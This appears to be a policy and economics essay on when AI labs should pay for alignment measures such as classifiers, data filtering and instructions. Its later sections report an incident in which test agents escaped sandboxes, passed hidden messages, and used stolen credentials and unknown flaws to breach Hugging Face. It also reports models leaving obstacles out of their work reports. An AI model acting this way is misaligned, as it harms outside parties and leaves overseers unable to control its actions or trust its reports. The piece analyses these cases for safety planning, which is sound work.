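Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which it described in early 2025, are separate models that check a hosted model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In its tests, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computing needed for each answer by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

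A year later, Anthropic described a successor that uses less computing. A very simple check of the main model's internal activity screens every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to a more computationally intensive classifier. *Deep Ignorance* saves computing in the same way, by using a keyword search to decide which documents need a closer look. Anthropic puts the new system's overhead at about 1% and its rate of refusing harmless requests at 0.05%.

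A small overhead on every answer can cost more than filtering the training data once. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on pretraining a model and $500 million on answering requests over the model's life. The filter, at 0.83% of the pretraining cost, would cost about $0.8 million, compared with about $119 million for the original classifiers and $5 million for their successor. If little harm happened in the meantime, waiting a year for the better classifiers would have saved far more than waiting for a cheaper scrubber usually did.

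The comparison is unfair because the two measures achieve different results. If a lab discovers a danger after training, it can add a safeguard to the current model, but it can filter the data only for the next one. A safeguard can also stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. But it leaves the knowledge in place for anyone who gets past it, and Rathi and Radford point out that people have found cheap ways to do so. With a hosted model, a lab can reasonably pay for both, since the filter adds so little to the cost.

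The cheapest late measure is an instruction. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests of whether they mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, and found that they substantially reduced these omissions. The instructions addressed behavior rather than dangerous knowledge, but they show how little a late fix can cost. If they added 200 tokens to a 50,000-token session, the model would have 0.4% more text to process. OpenAI could also change them without further training.

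The instructions apply only where OpenAI adds them. A company that builds its own product on the same model has to write similar ones, and the model itself still tends to leave out obstacles.

None of these late measures protects a model once its weights are public. The classifiers and instructions are separate from the weights. They work on a hosted model because every request passes through the lab's servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. A published model's protection has to be in the weights themselves. Filtering the training data is the most durable way to do this tested so far, though further training can still weaken the protection. A thief who copies a hosted model's weights can also run it without the classifiers and instructions.

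## How a lab can decide when to pay each alignment cost

A lab should decide early whether it will publish a model's weights, because publishing them makes most safety measures added later useless. If the lab keeps the model on its own servers, it has more choice about when to add each measure, and the cheapest time depends on the measure.

The lab then needs to know whether the measure is integral or an add-on. It can test this by adding the measure late to a saved copy of the model and exposing that copy to whatever the real model will face. That means jailbreaks and the lab's own later training and, if the lab publishes the model's weights, retraining by people who want to remove the measure. If the measure still works afterwards, the lab can treat it as an add-on.

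A lab can start with its own record to estimate how likely the need is. If three of its last ten models had a fault, 30% is a reasonable first guess for the next one, though a more capable model may behave differently. A small trial can improve the guess. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding whether to adopt AI, treats a pilot as a middle course between committing and waiting. Unlike waiting, a pilot teaches a company something about its own operations, and the company can still back out afterward. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that waiting has option value only if a real decision follows. A lab that plans to fix something later should therefore set a date for deciding and say who will decide.

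With estimates of the interim harm and the date of the next base model, the lab can choose among the four options:

| Choice | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Build in | The late version doesn't last, and the lab will publish the weights or expects serious harm before the next model | Filtering weapons-related biology out of pretraining data |
| Provision | The need is uncertain, and a small step now makes a later addition much cheaper | Saving copies of the model during training |
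| Retrofit | The late version lasts, and the lab can add it before much harm occurs | Adding instructions to a coding agent |
| Renewal | A new base model is due soon, and the harm until then is small or a temporary safeguard can contain it | Removing a minor fault from the data for the next run |

If none of these fits, for instance because the harm would be permanent and no known measure prevents it, the lab should hold the model back.

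### Two worked cases

Suppose a base-model run costs 100 units and filtering the data beforehand costs 1. If retraining is the only durable remedy, a lab that skips the filter and later needs it pays 101 for a new run and the filter. By the break-even formula, filtering early is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above about 1%, ignoring discounting and any harm done before the replacement model is ready. If the unfiltered model would do 100 units of harm in that time, the threshold falls to 0.5%. If there is no such harm but filtering removes abilities worth 4 units to customers, the threshold is about 5%.

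The answer changes if the lab has another remedy:

| Response if the need arises | Cost of responding late, including harm | Break-even chance of need |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model now | 101 | 1% |
| Run classifiers around a hosted model | 5 | 20% |
| Wait four months for the next base model, with 4 units of harm meanwhile | 4 | 25% |
| Wait four months, with no harm meanwhile | 0 | None, since waiting is always cheaper |

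The lab will pay for the next base model anyway, and will filter its data if the need is real, whether or not it filtered the current model's data. If the new model is due in four months, filtering early prevents only the harm done in those months. If that harm would be 100 units, the threshold is back at 1%. If the weights are public, the harm continues after the new model arrives, so the lab can't use the figures for waiting.

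Now suppose the lab wants a behavioral trait, such as admitting mistakes. Training for it throughout costs 1 unit, while training for it near the end costs 0.1 and gets a similar result. Both happen before release, so neither adds interim harm, and late training is the better choice unless the difference in results is worth more than 0.9 units. If a run costs $100 million, that is $900,000. A gap of 2 percentage points, like the one Tice and colleagues found, would justify training throughout only if each point were worth more than $450,000. For the 19-point gap in Minder and colleagues' experiment, the threshold is about $47,000 a point.

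The possibility of choosing the wrong trait strengthens the case for late training. If there is a 10% chance that the lab will have to redo the work, and redoing early training means another full run, the early version costs 11.1 units on average and the late one 0.11. But if a new base model is due within months, the lab can correct the trait there at the ordinary cost. The gap then shrinks to about 0.9 units again, plus any harm the wrong trait does in the meantime, so early training becomes less risky. The late version may still be worth adding to the model already in service. If it prevents 0.05 units of harm a month, the harm prevented will equal its cost after two months.

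### Estimating interim harm

An incident in July 2026 is an example of interim harm. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly a research model it never planned to release. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks on their own in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during training in May, agents began leaving each other messages in a shared service for installing software, and then used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt it in early July after the agents' activity crashed it, but agents soon found another way through. Many were stuck on very hard test problems and looked for the answers elsewhere. From July 10 they used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

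According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI's security team detected the activity on July 19, and the company disclosed its role two days later.

The investigation is the easiest part to price. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that OpenAI had spent 3 million hours of chip time on it by early August, which three outside experts valued at $4 million to $15 million. That chip time may have come from OpenAI's existing research budget, but it still counts as a cost because OpenAI could have used it for other work.

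Delay probably cost OpenAI more than computing did. The company paused reinforcement learning on models it meant to release, put its largest planned run on hold and delayed its Astra model. If a new model would add $50 million a month to a lab's profits, a two-month delay would cost $100 million, many times the computing bill. An outside analyst would also have to estimate losses at Hugging Face and at four other services the agents breached.

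California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state wants $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000. But *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits they produced, which could cost the company far more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

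A lab should keep two totals, one for its own costs and one for everybody's losses. A fine belongs only in the first, because the state receives what the lab pays. If OpenAI compensated Hugging Face for a loss, the payment would also belong only in the first, because the second would already include that loss.

#### How much could earlier spending have prevented?

H should include only the harm a particular measure would prevent, and the incident had several causes. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had increasingly rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. The 898 test problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. OpenAI had also left off safeguards it uses for public models. Alignment work in pretraining might not have survived later training that rewarded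 the opposite behavior.

Monitoring is a more plausible remedy. OpenAI reports that the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had by then studied the incident and made its monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior, so an earlier system might have caught less. An alert also doesn't guarantee a response. A security tool flagged suspicious agent activity on June 27, and staff decided the test didn't need to stop. In tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This suggests that an easy add-on could have helped a great deal, though OpenAI measured that effect after the incident too.

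A lab can estimate the harm a safety measure would prevent by multiplying the loss expected from an incident by the reduction in its probability. If an incident would cost $200 million, and monitoring lowers its yearly chance from 10% to 6%, monitoring is worth $8 million a year. After an incident, the lab should still use the chance as it looked beforehand. If it used 100% instead, and assumed that monitoring prevents the same 40% of incidents, monitoring would look worth $80 million.

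The lab should also start counting harm before release. OpenAI never planned to release the research model, so an analyst who counted only harm to OpenAI's customers would have found none. An agent's first use begins when it can run code that might reach other systems, which can happen during training.

### Releasing a model whose harms are uncertain

A lab can release a model to learn about its faults or test it longer first, and the better choice depends partly on how people discover harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a similar problem for a whole economy, where each industry can switch to a faster-growing technology. In their example, the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half the industries using the technology by then can't switch back.

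By Bayes' rule, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls with each year that passes without one, from 20% to about 8% after 20 years. Switching to the new technology therefore becomes worthwhile for more industries over time. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Adoption is slower for the faster-growing technology because the damage it can do grows with its capabilities, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

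In that model, people learn about the danger just by waiting. Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only through use, and sooner with more use. Suppose there are two periods, and the second counts for 90% as much as the first. Full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3 per period. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 33%. If people can learn from use and withdraw, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 49% chance, because the first period shows whether to continue, even though it may bring a loss on average.

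If withdrawal is impossible, it is better to start smaller. At a 30% chance of harm, the best initial scale is about 59% of full use, compared with 100% when adoption is reversible. (These figures come from Gans's payoffs, because two formulas printed in the January 2024 draft do not follow from them.)

A hosted model that a lab can withdraw within days is close to Gans's reversible case. If its faults appear only in real work, a limited early release can be a sensible way to find them. Publishing weights is the irreversible case, so the lab should learn as much as it can before doing so. But a hosted model can also do things that withdrawing it won't undo. In the Hugging Face incident, agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, and anyone who had seen the data would still know it after the agents were stopped.

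Acemoglu and Lensman also show that companies adopt a technology too quickly if they bear only part of the harm. A tax equal to the expected damage they would otherwise ignore could correct this. Governments could also keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the estimated risk has fallen. A lab could similarly offer a new model for low-stakes work first. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, argues that in many scenarios, making companies liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability works only if people can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. The Hugging Face breach was traceable, but it might be harder to trace the harm from a slow rise in bad medical advice.

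#### When to pay for research

Alignment research is a different kind of expense because its results can also protect later models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a lab that can pause development for 12 months to do safety research, at any point in what would otherwise be 18 months of very rapid progress. If research is equally productive throughout and its results keep their value, pausing immediately is best and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

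Waiting does better if safety research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best time to start a pause is then the tenth month, but this only lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27%, from 30% with an immediate pause. In the version where research stays equally productive, a pause that begins after about month 17 does more harm than good, because a dangerous model is already in use and little of the remaining danger can still be prevented. Within this model, starting research too soon is a much smaller mistake than starting it very late, though the 75% and several other inputs are one group's judgments, not measurements.

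### When rivals don't wait

A lab that delays a release to make it safer bears the cost of the delay, while other people get much of the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such a lab may lose customers to less cautious rivals.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on this problem. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, but it alone gains the better chance of winning. The labs get through the period of rapid progress in 18 months, while a common rule chosen for their own joint benefit would stretch it to 69. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all three.

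In this model, more safety research only partly substitutes for slowing down. If all three labs had to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their computing, they would respond by also putting more into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if they also coordinated their speed. The result depends heavily on how much more the prize is worth to a lab that arrives early. Gan did not measure this, but chose a value that makes competing labs use half their computing for capability research.

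*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about competition. It models companies that build products on another firm's AI model and finds that competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. Minimum safety rules raise this investment further. But the level that maximizes the industry's profits may be too low for the public.

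The two results may apply to different kinds of safety. A company that uses a model for customer service can see whether the model embarrasses customers, and will pay for one that doesn't. The company has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that the lab's agents will break into a stranger's servers. If this explanation is right, competition should lead labs to fix the faults that buyers notice and neglect the rest.

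Suppose an early measure costs 1 unit and delays a release by a month, during which the lab loses 5 units of profit to rivals. The measure prevents 20 units of harm, but the lab would bear only 2 of them. Adopting it would cost the lab 6 units to save 2, so the lab skips it, even though most of the lost profit would only move to other companies. If every lab has to adopt the measure, fewer customers leave, just as building codes keep careful developers from losing business to careless ones. The lost profit might then fall to 0.5 units, and even a selfish lab would pay 1.5 units to avoid losing 2.

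A lab can avoid some of this conflict by doing early work that doesn't delay the release. For example, it can build and test a data filter while the previous model is still training. Considering delay as well as price makes a low-cost early measure more attractive, and a late measure that needs weeks of testing just before release less attractive.

### Signs of paying at the wrong time

A lab may be adding safety measures too early if it keeps repeating pretraining to revise its safety documents, or if later training routinely erases their effect. The same may be true if it uses an expensive measure to prevent a fault that doesn't appear even in comparison models trained without the measure. A single comparison model without the fault is weak evidence, because a precaution against a rare danger will usually look unnecessary.

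Repeated emergency fixes are a sign that a lab did alignment work too late, especially if it had seen the fault before release. So is a pause in training to install monitoring that the lab already uses elsewhere, as happened in part at OpenAI. A lab has also waited too long if customers have built products around the faulty behavior, or if people already have copies of the model that the lab can't change.

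If a fault returns in every new model after the lab has patched the old one, the lab is probably spending money at the wrong stage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log such incidents and trace the most serious ones to the training or deployment conditions that caused them. At OpenAI, a stronger sandbox would make it harder for agents to escape, but it wouldn't change any training that rewards them for trying. The company is therefore also changing its training to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.
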